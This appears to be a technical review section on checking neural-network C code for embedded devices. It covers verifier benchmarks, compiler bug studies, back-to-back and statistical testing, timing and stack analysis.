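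Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs, each with one property to check. The property holds in 450 programs and fails in 462. All the programs use 32-bit floating point, and the largest networks have about 170,000 parameters. They generated the network code with onnx2c and keras2c, both tools for microcontrollers.

For functions of one variable, the group found the answers by trying every 32-bit input. Other networks were built so that their answers are known. For example, if x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) is zero exactly when at least one of them is 1. Using expressions like this, the group turned each logical formula into a network that violates its property exactly when the formula has a solution.

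Two categories come from the 2022 neural network verification competition. The group ran the competition's counterexamples through the C code and dropped 2 of the 208 false properties because none of their counterexamples still worked. It had no similar check for the 125 true properties, so their labels depend on verifiers that assume real arithmetic.

Each verifier ran with the settings its developers had chosen for SV-COMP 2024, the annual software verification competition, and had 900 seconds of processor time, 15 GB of memory and four processor cores per program. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%. The table shows three of the verifiers. PeSCo chooses among CPAchecker's methods.

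| Verifier | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |

CBMC solved the most programs, but mainly by finding violations. The first column shows how many true properties each verifier proved, and even ESBMC confirmed only 76 of 450 (17%). The study's five authors all work on ESBMC, although they say they did not change it for the comparison.

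#### Wrong alarms and wrong proofs

A wrong "unsafe" verdict wastes time, but the engineer can often detect the error. CBMC and ESBMC print a full counterexample, so the engineer can compile the program and run it on that input. If the output meets the property, the alarm was false, and the property remains undecided. Pinaka, another of the eight verifiers, raised 82 false alarms without printing any counterexamples.

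When a verifier wrongly reports "safe", it gives no counterexample that developers could run to check the verdict. Ten of PeSCo's 34 "safe" verdicts were wrong, all on networks built from logical formulas. A team that relied on PeSCo's verdicts would have accepted networks with known violations.

According to Kroening and colleagues, SV-COMP awards 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for finding a real bug, and deducts 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof. On this scale, ESBMC would score 238 points on the benchmark, PeSCo −247 and CBMC −1,499. CBMC's results are still more useful than PeSCo's for a safety argument, because all of CBMC's "safe" verdicts were right and its alarms can be tested.

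A very quick verdict is a warning sign, because nearly all the wrong verdicts came within the first few seconds, while correct ones were spread more evenly over the 900 seconds.

### The mathematical library

Many of the false alarms involve functions such as expf and tanhf from C's mathematical library, which 180 of the programs call. The generated files call these functions but don't contain their code. One of the eight verifiers, 2LS, stops when it finds such a call, and CPAchecker reports most of them as unsupported. CBMC assumes that most of these functions can return any number, or sometimes any number within a plausible range. If expf(1) can be −3, for instance, the solver can easily find a false violation of the property that an exponential is positive.

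Manino and colleagues therefore added the source code of two libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH, to each program and repeated the tests. The table gives the number of correct and wrong verdicts on all 912 programs.

| Verifier | Calls only: correct / wrong | With MUSL: correct / wrong | With CORE-MATH: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 / 121 | 354 / 25 | 375 / 69 |
| Pinaka | 115 / 82 | 123 / 5 | 112 / 24 |
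| ESBMC | 162 / 0 | 147 / 3 | 131 / 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 / 10 | 46 / 45 | 48 / 10 |
| UAutomizer | 36 / 12 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Including the MUSL source code removed most of CBMC's and Pinaka's false alarms, because the solver could no longer choose arbitrary results. It also gave the verifiers more code to analyse. ESBMC, which already contains parts of MUSL, solved fewer programs. PeSCo's wrong "safe" verdicts rose from 10 to 27, and UAutomizer reached no verdict on any program.

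Some false alarms have causes other than the library. CBMC raised 24 on the networks built from logical formulas, which use only ReLU. When the group ran the networks on the inputs CBMC reported, the outputs did not violate the properties.

Libraries round these functions differently, so a proof about a device needs the source code of the device's own library, even if this slows the verifier down.

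Sena and colleagues avoided the library by replacing each activation function with a lookup table. If a function's slope never exceeds λ, a table with N evenly spaced entries over an interval of length L has an error of at most ε when

N ≥ 1 + L·λ/ε.

The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so a lookup table accurate to within 0.01 between −20 and 20 needs 1,001 entries. The verifier checks the network that runs on the device only if the device uses the same table. In tests on a small character classifier, refining the table's inputs from one decimal place to two changed one verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". With three decimal places, 55 of 75 checks ran out of memory or time.

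### Why whole networks are out of reach

The next table gives the results by category, without library source code. The percentages are averages over all eight verifiers, and the numbers in brackets show wrong verdicts.

| Category | Programs | Correct | Wrong | CBMC | ESBMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% | 69 (7) | 72 |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% | 23 (33) | 27 |
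| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% | 22 (33) | 25 |
| Networks with a small Lipschitz constant | 108 | 9.8% | 0% | 55 | 16 |
| Networks built from logical formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 41 (24) | 16 |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% | 45 | 6 |
| Networks that repair bit patterns | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% | 36 (24) | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 0% | 80 | 0 |
| Probability density | 35 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

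The single layers have only 2 to 10 elements, and fewer than half of their programs call the mathematical library. The programs for activation functions are shorter, but 77% of them call the library, which explains why verifiers return more wrong verdicts on them.

The reinforcement-learning networks, which perform control tasks such as docking a spacecraft, have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. Even at 64 neurons per layer, computing the second hidden layer from the first takes 4,096 multiplications, and a bit-level formula contains a floating-point multiplier and adder for each one. The 3% average comes from CBMC alone, since the other seven verifiers solved none of these programs. The probability-density networks have two or three hidden layers of 32 to 64 neurons, and no verifier solved any of their programs, including the 13 with known violations.

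ESBMC's proofs were limited to small networks. Among the networks with a small Lipschitz constant, it confirmed true properties only for the narrowest, which have 69 to 77 parameters. It solved all 12 programs built from logical formulas with five variables, whose networks have 122 to 322 parameters. It solved four of the programs with eight variables and none of those with more.

Network verifiers can handle much larger models because they use linear bounds and branch and bound, and Manino and colleagues plan to adapt these techniques to floating-point code. For now, source-level proof is practical for very small layers and some activation functions. An engineer could use it to check the code for one pooling or normalisation layer at a reduced size, and prove the property of the whole network by another method.

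Fixed-point code may be easier to verify. Sena and colleagues used ESBMC to prove one property for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 hidden neurons. They first used Frama-C to compute an interval for every variable, then added the intervals to the code as assumptions. In their tests on smaller networks, this made some proofs up to a hundred times faster. But they chose the property that caused other tools the fewest timeouts. Their 32-bit format also had only 4 fractional bits, so every weight was a multiple of 1/16, which is very coarse for a network that runs on an aircraft.

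### Progress since 2018

*NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2023) presented the first version of the benchmark, with 607 properties and 32 networks. All six verifiers the group tried returned many wrong verdicts. The benchmark then became part of SV-COMP 2024, and verifier developers told the group that they had fixed many of the errors before the competition.

The group also ran earlier and later versions of ESBMC on the 912 programs of version 2.0.

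| Competition year | Correct | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 10 | 73 |
| 2021 | 211 | 34 | 81 |
| 2022 | 421 | 234 | 81 |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

ESBMC's high scores in 2022 and 2023 came from a faulty implementation of k-induction, which made it declare many programs safe without a valid proof. Although the tool had been competing every year, its developers did not discover the fault until they had a benchmark with known answers.

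ESBMC has become more reliable since then, but the number of programs it solves has not grown steadily. The 2026 version solved about half as many as the 2025 version and ran out of time on the rest. A team that depends on ESBMC should therefore test its version on programs with known answers, and repeat the test after each update.

### Cheaper proofs: no overflow and no stray memory access

Software verifiers can also check for errors that make a C program's behaviour undefined, regardless of what the network is supposed to compute. Kroening and colleagues list out-of-bounds array accesses, invalid pointers, arithmetic overflow, division by zero and shifts by too many bits, among others. CBMC inserts an assertion before each operation that might fail, so the engineer does not have to write any. Proving these assertions helps establish that the source program is safe, which CompCert's theorem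 requires.

These checks are often easier than checking the network's property because they depend on much less of the computation. In generated code with constant loop bounds, most array indices depend only on the loop counters. Once the verifier has unrolled the loops, each of these indices is a constant that it can compare with the array's size. Lookup tables are an exception because their indices depend on the data.

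Overflow depends on the data too, but loose bounds may be enough. Take the 7-bit version of the two-input example on a microcontroller with 16-bit integers. The intervals h1 ≤ 79 and h2 ≤ 104 were far too loose to prove y ≤ 0.546, but they show that the last sum is at most

90·79 + 70·104 + 1,664 = 16,054,

well below the limit of 32,767. The hidden layer's sums also fit.

The engineer has to make sure the checks are switched on. In one of Kroening and colleagues' examples, CBMC reports success for an absolute-value function, but only because the program contains no assertions. With the overflow check enabled, CBMC finds in a few milliseconds that the function fails for −2,147,483,648, whose positive counterpart does not fit into 32 bits. Sena and colleagues switched off the checks for array bounds, pointers and division by zero in their experiments, so anyone relying on their proofs needs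 separate evidence that the code has no such errors.

*AutoSOUP* (2026) presents a tool that automatically builds harnesses for memory-safety checks and records the loop limits and assumptions behind each result. Its tests covered components of four embedded operating systems. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 contains only properties of computed values, so it does not measure how far run-time error checks scale on neural-network code.

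## Testing the compiled program on the target

Software verifiers can prove run-time safety and the correctness of small layers, but often no proof covers the kernel library, some compiler stages or the chip. The engineer has to check these parts by running the program and comparing its results with a reference.

### How compilers get networks wrong

Deep-learning compilers sometimes miscompile networks, often without an error message. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for bugs in Google's compiler for its own accelerators. Although the compiler already had nearly 200,000 test cases, the search led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, and another 103 findings were under review. In most cases the compiled program ran normally but returned wrong numbers.

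The lowest-level code generation accounted for 43% of the fixed bugs, rewrites of the network graph for 25%, and the handling of number formats for 14%. The rest were in code for special processor cores and custom kernels. One bug depended on array size, and a test with 200 elements would have missed it. The compiled code found the element to overwrite by comparing an 8-bit index with each position in the array, also stored in 8 bits. Position 261 wraps around to 5, so writing element 5 of a 300-element array also overwrote element 261.

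The numbers of wrong-result bugs and crash bugs found depend on how people look for them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, counted high-priority bug reports from one year. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, studied fixed bugs in the part of the PyTorch compiler that extracts the graph from Python code. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers*, built a fuzzer, which generates test programs automatically, and ran it on TVM and ONNX Runtime.

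| Bugs | Total | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch compiler, high-priority reports | 138 | 57 (41%) |
| PyTorch compiler, graph extraction | 123 | 28 (23%) |
| TVM and ONNX Runtime, confirmed fuzzer findings | 42 | 6 (14%) |

Crashes are easier to notice than wrong results, so the lower shares probably understate how common wrong results are. Google's group steered its AI agents away from crashes, which explains its high share. None of these figures is the probability that a compiler will miscompile a particular network.

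Shen and colleagues found 42 confirmed bugs, 33 of them in optimisations. Li and colleagues examined 116 PyTorch bugs that silently gave wrong outputs. The compiler had mistranslated operators in 44 cases, mishandled memory in 39 and captured the wrong graph in 23. Five existing testing tools together detected only 33.8% of the bugs in a benchmark of such errors.

Most of this evidence comes from server software. *Revealing Compiler-Platform Interaction Issues in Deep Learning Pipelines Through Cross-Layer Constraints* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to embedded devices because its tests account for memory sizes and data alignment. The tests found 36 issues in three compilers, 21 of which involved the target hardware. Four earlier tools missed about 86% of those 21. The count covers crashes and wrong decisions to accept or reject a model, but not wrong outputs.

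### Back-to-back testing

*Back-to-back testing* runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. For a quantised network, it can work as follows:

1. Choose two references, the trained model and an integer model with exactly the rounding rules that the proof assumed.
2. Save the inputs after preprocessing and give every version the same bytes. Otherwise a different way of resizing images can look like a compiler bug.
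3. Run the release binary on the device. A desktop build may use other instructions and another kernel library.
4. Compare the outputs. The device should match the integer model bit for bit and the trained model within the error bound.
5. If they differ by more than that, compare the layers and find the first one that diverges.
6. Turn the faulty layer into a small test that runs on its own, and repeat that test after every change to the toolchain.

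#### Choosing the tolerance

Shen and colleagues count a result as wrong when outputs differ by more than 0.001, a common threshold in compiler testing. This threshold is too loose for the two-input example. If the compiler stored the constant as 0.1009 instead of 0.1, the output at (0, 1) would rise from 0.5455 to 0.5464 and violate the property, but the test would pass.

The tolerance should come from the error bound. Rounding in 32-bit floats changes the example's output by at most 0.0000005, so two correct 32-bit builds can differ by at most 0.000001. A difference of 0.0001 is within the 0.0005 margin, so the property would still hold at that input. But it would show that the error bound is wrong, and the argument for all the untested inputs depends on that bound.

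#### Finding the first divergence

A difference may first become noticeable in a layer far from its cause, so the engineer should compare the layers one at a time on the same inputs, as with te-comp. A tool by Cano and colleagues automates this. It splits a large graph into pieces, runs each piece on the accelerator, and compares the output with that of an unfused version. If the two differ, it then compares the piece's output with that of a slower software reference.

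Random inputs for such pieces cause false alarms. A negative number under a square root gives "not a number", which counts as a mismatch even if both versions return it. Random inputs can also hide a bug when both versions return infinity, because the two results compare as equal. Cano and colleagues therefore work backwards through each piece to find input ranges that avoid both problems. An engineer with a small network can instead record the inputs that each layer receives in normal runs.

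Inspecting intermediate values can also make the bug disappear. In one of Google's cases, the program was meant to compute a rounding error by rounding x to 16 bits and subtracting the result from x. The fused kernel kept everything in 32-bit registers and skipped the rounding, so all 131,072 results were zero. When engineers split the kernel to inspect the intermediate values, the program stored them in 16 bits and the results became correct. Google's tool instead stops the processor at the start of the kernel and reads the registers step by step.

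Microcontroller code has a similar problem with shared buffers. If an engineer marks every layer's result as an output, the memory planner has to keep all the results, and a bug caused by overlapping buffers disappears. Using a hardware debugger to pause the original program after each layer leaves the memory layout unchanged.

When copying whole arrays takes too long, Cano and colleagues compute each array's minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, which need only 16 bytes. These four numbers stay the same if two elements swap places, so a checksum that depends on the order of the bytes is a better choice for integer code that should be bit-exact.

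### Inputs worth adding

A test set collected to measure accuracy mostly contains ordinary inputs. The bug studies and the arithmetic of quantised networks suggest several additions:

- **Inputs near a decision boundary.** The engineer can take test inputs on which the two leading classes almost tie, and the input at which the verifier found the smallest margin. In the two-input example that is (0, 1).
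- **Saturating activations.** Inputs that push neurons to both ends of the 8-bit range test the clamps, and inputs that make the sums as large as possible test the accumulators.
- **Rounding ties.** In the 7-bit version of the example, x1 = 92/128 and x2 = 52/128 give a hidden sum of 79·92 − 45·52 = 4,928, which is exactly 38.5 steps. A device that rounds ties upwards returns 39, and one that rounds them to the even number returns 38. When a kernel scales by a 32-bit multiplier, exact ties are rare, so the engineer may have to construct a sum for one layer and feed it in directly.
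- **Image borders and awkward sizes.** Bright pixels at the edge reveal wrong padding. Layers whose width is not a multiple of the processor's vector width test the code for leftover elements.
- **Extreme values for functions such as tanh.** Of the 23 PyTorch bugs that Li and colleagues traced to low-level code generation, 13 needed extreme inputs to numerically sensitive operators.
- **Several runs in a row.** One PyTorch bug gave correct results for four runs and then repeated the fourth result, because the compiler reused an outdated graph. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) describes a search for bugs of this kind in four frameworks, which yielded 135 candidate reports before filtering. On a microcontroller, old values left in a buffer can have a similar effect, so the test should also change the order of the inputs.

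### What a passed test supports

If the program fails on a randomly drawn input with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 100, this is about 37%, so a hundred passes are weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, find the p for which n passes would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

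For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If a program passes on all 4,288 samples of the helicopter weight estimator's test set, the limit on p is 3/4,288, or about 0.07%.

The limit applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample, so passing on summer flights is weak evidence that the program will pass on winter flights. The draws must also be independent. Samples from the same flight may be so similar that 4,288 of them provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent samples. Hand-picked difficult inputs don't belong in the count. If the program fails once and the team repairs it, the team needs a fresh sample, because it has fitted the repair to the old one.

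Confirming that a failure rate is low takes a very large sample. At 100 milliseconds per run, testing for a limit of one failure in a thousand runs takes 5 minutes, and one in a million takes three and a half days. One in a billion would take more than nine years. Even then, the property could fail on an input that an attacker can find.

### ProCerDCL

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, developed a statistical test for compiled networks. It draws random inputs, runs the original and the compiled model on each, and counts how often the predicted classes differ. The user chooses a tolerated rate θ, a separation η and an error probability δ. If p is the true rate of disagreement, the possible verdicts are:

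- accept, which asserts p ≤ θ
- reject, which asserts p > θ + η
- inconclusive

The probabilities of a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection are each at most δ. ProCerDCL doesn't need access to the compiler or the weights.

The test checks its evidence repeatedly and stops as soon as it can decide. An ordinary confidence limit would not allow this, because someone who recomputes it after every draw and stops at a favourable moment gets many chances to be lucky. ProCerDCL uses limits that hold at all checks together. One version divides δ among the checks. The other uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain p at once with the stated probability. If neither version can decide, the test gives up after about

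(√(3θ) + √(2(θ + η)))² · ln(1/δ) / η²

draws. For θ = 1%, η = 0.5% and δ = 1%, that is 22,105.

#### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues compiled 21 combinations of image classifier and dataset with two compilers, TorchInductor and NVIDIA's TensorRT. For each combination and compiler, they tested small random changes to 20 images, for a total of 840 tests. With θ = 0.1%, the tool accepted 817, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided. The median test took 13,312 draws, each with one run of each model.

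Stricter limits can require many more draws. On four combinations with about 50 images each, a limit of 0.1% took between 12,000 and 38,000 draws on average. At 0.01%, the most difficult combination took about 2 million draws per image, and the tool accepted only 1 of 50 images. With changes half as large, it accepted all 50 after about 130,000 draws. If a device takes 100 milliseconds per run, checking the neighbourhood of a single image takes 22 minutes with 13,312 draws and more than two days with 2 million.

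Fixing the sample size in advance can require fewer draws. If both models agree on all 4,603 draws, that supports a 0.1% limit on the disagreement rate with 99% confidence, while ProCerDCL needed at least 12,400 draws on average. But if the models disagree even once, the fixed sample no longer supports that limit. At TorchInductor's median disagreement rate of 0.041%, all 4,603 draws would agree only about 15% of the time. The sequential test is therefore most useful when rare disagreements are normal, as with floating-point code. The fixed plan is simpler for integer code that should be bit-exact.

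The group also compared ProCerDCL with PROVERO, an earlier statistical verifier, by using each on the compiled model alone to find how large random changes to an image can be before its predicted class changes too often. PROVERO needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws, even though its guarantee is weaker. It may give either answer when the rate of class changes lies between θ and θ + η.

Li and colleagues changed the weights of one layer before compilation to see which faults the method detects. The table's rates count only draws where the original model kept the image's class and the compiled model did not.

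| Relative error in the weights | Changed predictions, 1,000 test images | Disagreement rate near test images | Accepted / undecided / rejected, 30 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.025% | 30 / 0 / 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.038% | 26 / 4 / 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.10% | 12 / 11 / 7 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.21% | 9 / 5 / 16 |
| 120% | 18 | 3.8% | 7 / 0 / 23 |

Comparing predicted classes on the test set hardly reveals a 20% error in a layer. ProCerDCL does better, but it too compares only classes, and it rejects nothing when the error is 2%. Comparing the layer's numerical outputs, within a tolerance based on rounding, should expose even the 2% error.

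Two real TensorRT bugs were easier to detect. One replaced smooth interpolation between pixels with the nearest pixel's value, and ProCerDCL rejected all 30 neighbourhoods it tested. The other affected an attention layer, and ProCerDCL rejected 21 neighbourhoods, accepted 3 and left 6 undecided. An ordinary test set also exposed both bugs, which changed 52 and 1,942 predictions among 10,000 images.

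#### What the guarantee covers

An acceptance bounds how often the classes differ on inputs drawn from one distribution. Rare disagreements are still possible, and the bound does not cover inputs chosen to cause them. Because δ applies to each test separately, a claim about all 840 results together would need a smaller δ for each test.

The models must give the same answer to the same input every time, but batch size can change the answer because TensorRT chooses different kernels for different batch sizes. When Li and colleagues ran inputs one at a time instead of in batches of 256, 4 of 25,088 decisions changed on one network. A program that will process one image at a time on the device therefore needs to be tested one image at a time.

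All the experiments ran on graphics processors. Those with 8-bit networks measured only how well the networks withstand noise, not how often they agree with the originals. The method would work with a microcontroller attached to a test computer, provided the draws don't take too long.

### Worst-case execution time

A correct output that arrives too late can still cause an accident. The *worst-case execution time* depends on the exact instructions, their addresses and the hardware, so a bound for one build doesn't apply to the next.

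Measuring a program's execution time gives only a lower limit on the worst case. *Overview on Static Timing Analysis*, from the Hamburg University of Technology, says it is common but highly unsafe to add a safety margin of, say, 20% to the longest measured time, because the measured inputs may not include the one that takes longest.

Static timing analysis computes an upper limit without running the program. Hölscher, Heider and Chen (2026), in *LLTA*, describe the usual steps:

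1. Divide the program into *basic blocks*, sequences of instructions that the processor always executes from beginning to end.
2. Bound the number of iterations of every loop.
3. Bound the time of each block on the given processor. If there is an instruction cache, the first iteration of a loop may take longer than later ones.
4. Find the most expensive path. An integer linear program maximises the sum of each block's time multiplied by how often it runs, subject to the loop bounds and the program's branches.

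Suppose that, in the hidden layer of the two-input example, each product takes at most 12 cycles, each neuron another 20, and ReLU 5 cycles for a positive value and 3 otherwise. The layer has two neurons with two products each, so it takes at most 2·(20 + 2·12 + 5) = 98 cycles.

Network code suits timing analysis because its loops usually have constant bounds. An interpreter that can run any network is much harder to analyse. In *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020) therefore generated plain C code for each network and analysed it for Patmos, a processor designed for predictable timing, at 50 MHz. Their main example steers a model racing car and has to produce an output every 100 milliseconds.

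| Network | Bound in fixed point | Bound in floating point |
|---|---|---|
| Racing-car controller, 24,320 connections | 82.83 ms | 3,235 ms |
| LeNet-5, 60,000 parameters | 751.84 ms | 30,381 ms |

Only the fixed-point controller provably meets the deadline. The floating-point time bounds are about 40 times higher, partly because it is hard to predict how long floating-point calculations take. An engineer who switches to fixed point to meet a deadline has to check the property again.

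Average speed is a poor guide to the worst case. On a Raspberry Pi, TensorFlow Lite ran the controller in 0.096 milliseconds on average, while the generated C code took 0.98 milliseconds. Across a million runs, the longest time was 2.269 milliseconds for TensorFlow Lite and 1.401 milliseconds for the C code.

Hölscher and colleagues' tool LLTA analyses the timing of programs for two inexpensive microcontrollers, the MSP430FR5994 and the ESP32-C6. It works inside the compiler, where loops are easier to recognise, but also reads the finished binary, because only the linker determines the final addresses and adds library routines. If LLTA can't determine how long such a routine may take, it marks the timing bound as unsound. The group obtained its timing models by measuring the chips and does not guarantee that they are correct. LLTA also ignores pipelining, so it suits only simple processors.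 For complex ones, Hölscher and colleagues name the commercial tool aiT as the industrial reference.

The analysis is harder when the program runs on several cores. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) bounds the time of each layer separately and then searches for a schedule that distributes the layers over identical cores. Layers on different cores can delay each other when they use the shared memory. The study adds a margin to every bound instead of analysing these delays, so the result is safe only if the margin covers them. *MultiVic* (2025) presents a processor that avoids much of this problem by having one core move all the data on a schedule fixed at compile time. That schedule still depends on a worst-case model of the external memory.

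### Stack and memory use

The linker's report gives the exact size of the code, the weights and the statically allocated buffers. The stack, which holds local variables and return addresses, grows and shrinks while the program runs, so an analyser bounds its size by adding up the stack frames along the deepest chain of calls in the binary. If the main program needs 64 bytes, the network function 96 and a convolution 512, the chain needs 672 bytes, and an interrupt at the worst moment might add another 128. The analyser needs extra information from the engineer to handle recursion and calls through function pointers.

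Optimisation changes stack frame sizes. When the compiler inserts a function's body into its caller, the two frames merge, and the new frame may be larger or smaller than their sum. A useful cross-check is to fill the stack with a known pattern before a test and see afterwards how much of it has changed. Like a time measurement, this gives only a lower limit on the worst case.

Many microcontrollers don't detect a stack overflow. If the stack grows into the activation buffer, it overwrites the activations and the network computes with wrong values. The functional proof therefore also depends on the stack bound, which the engineer has to recompute for every release build.
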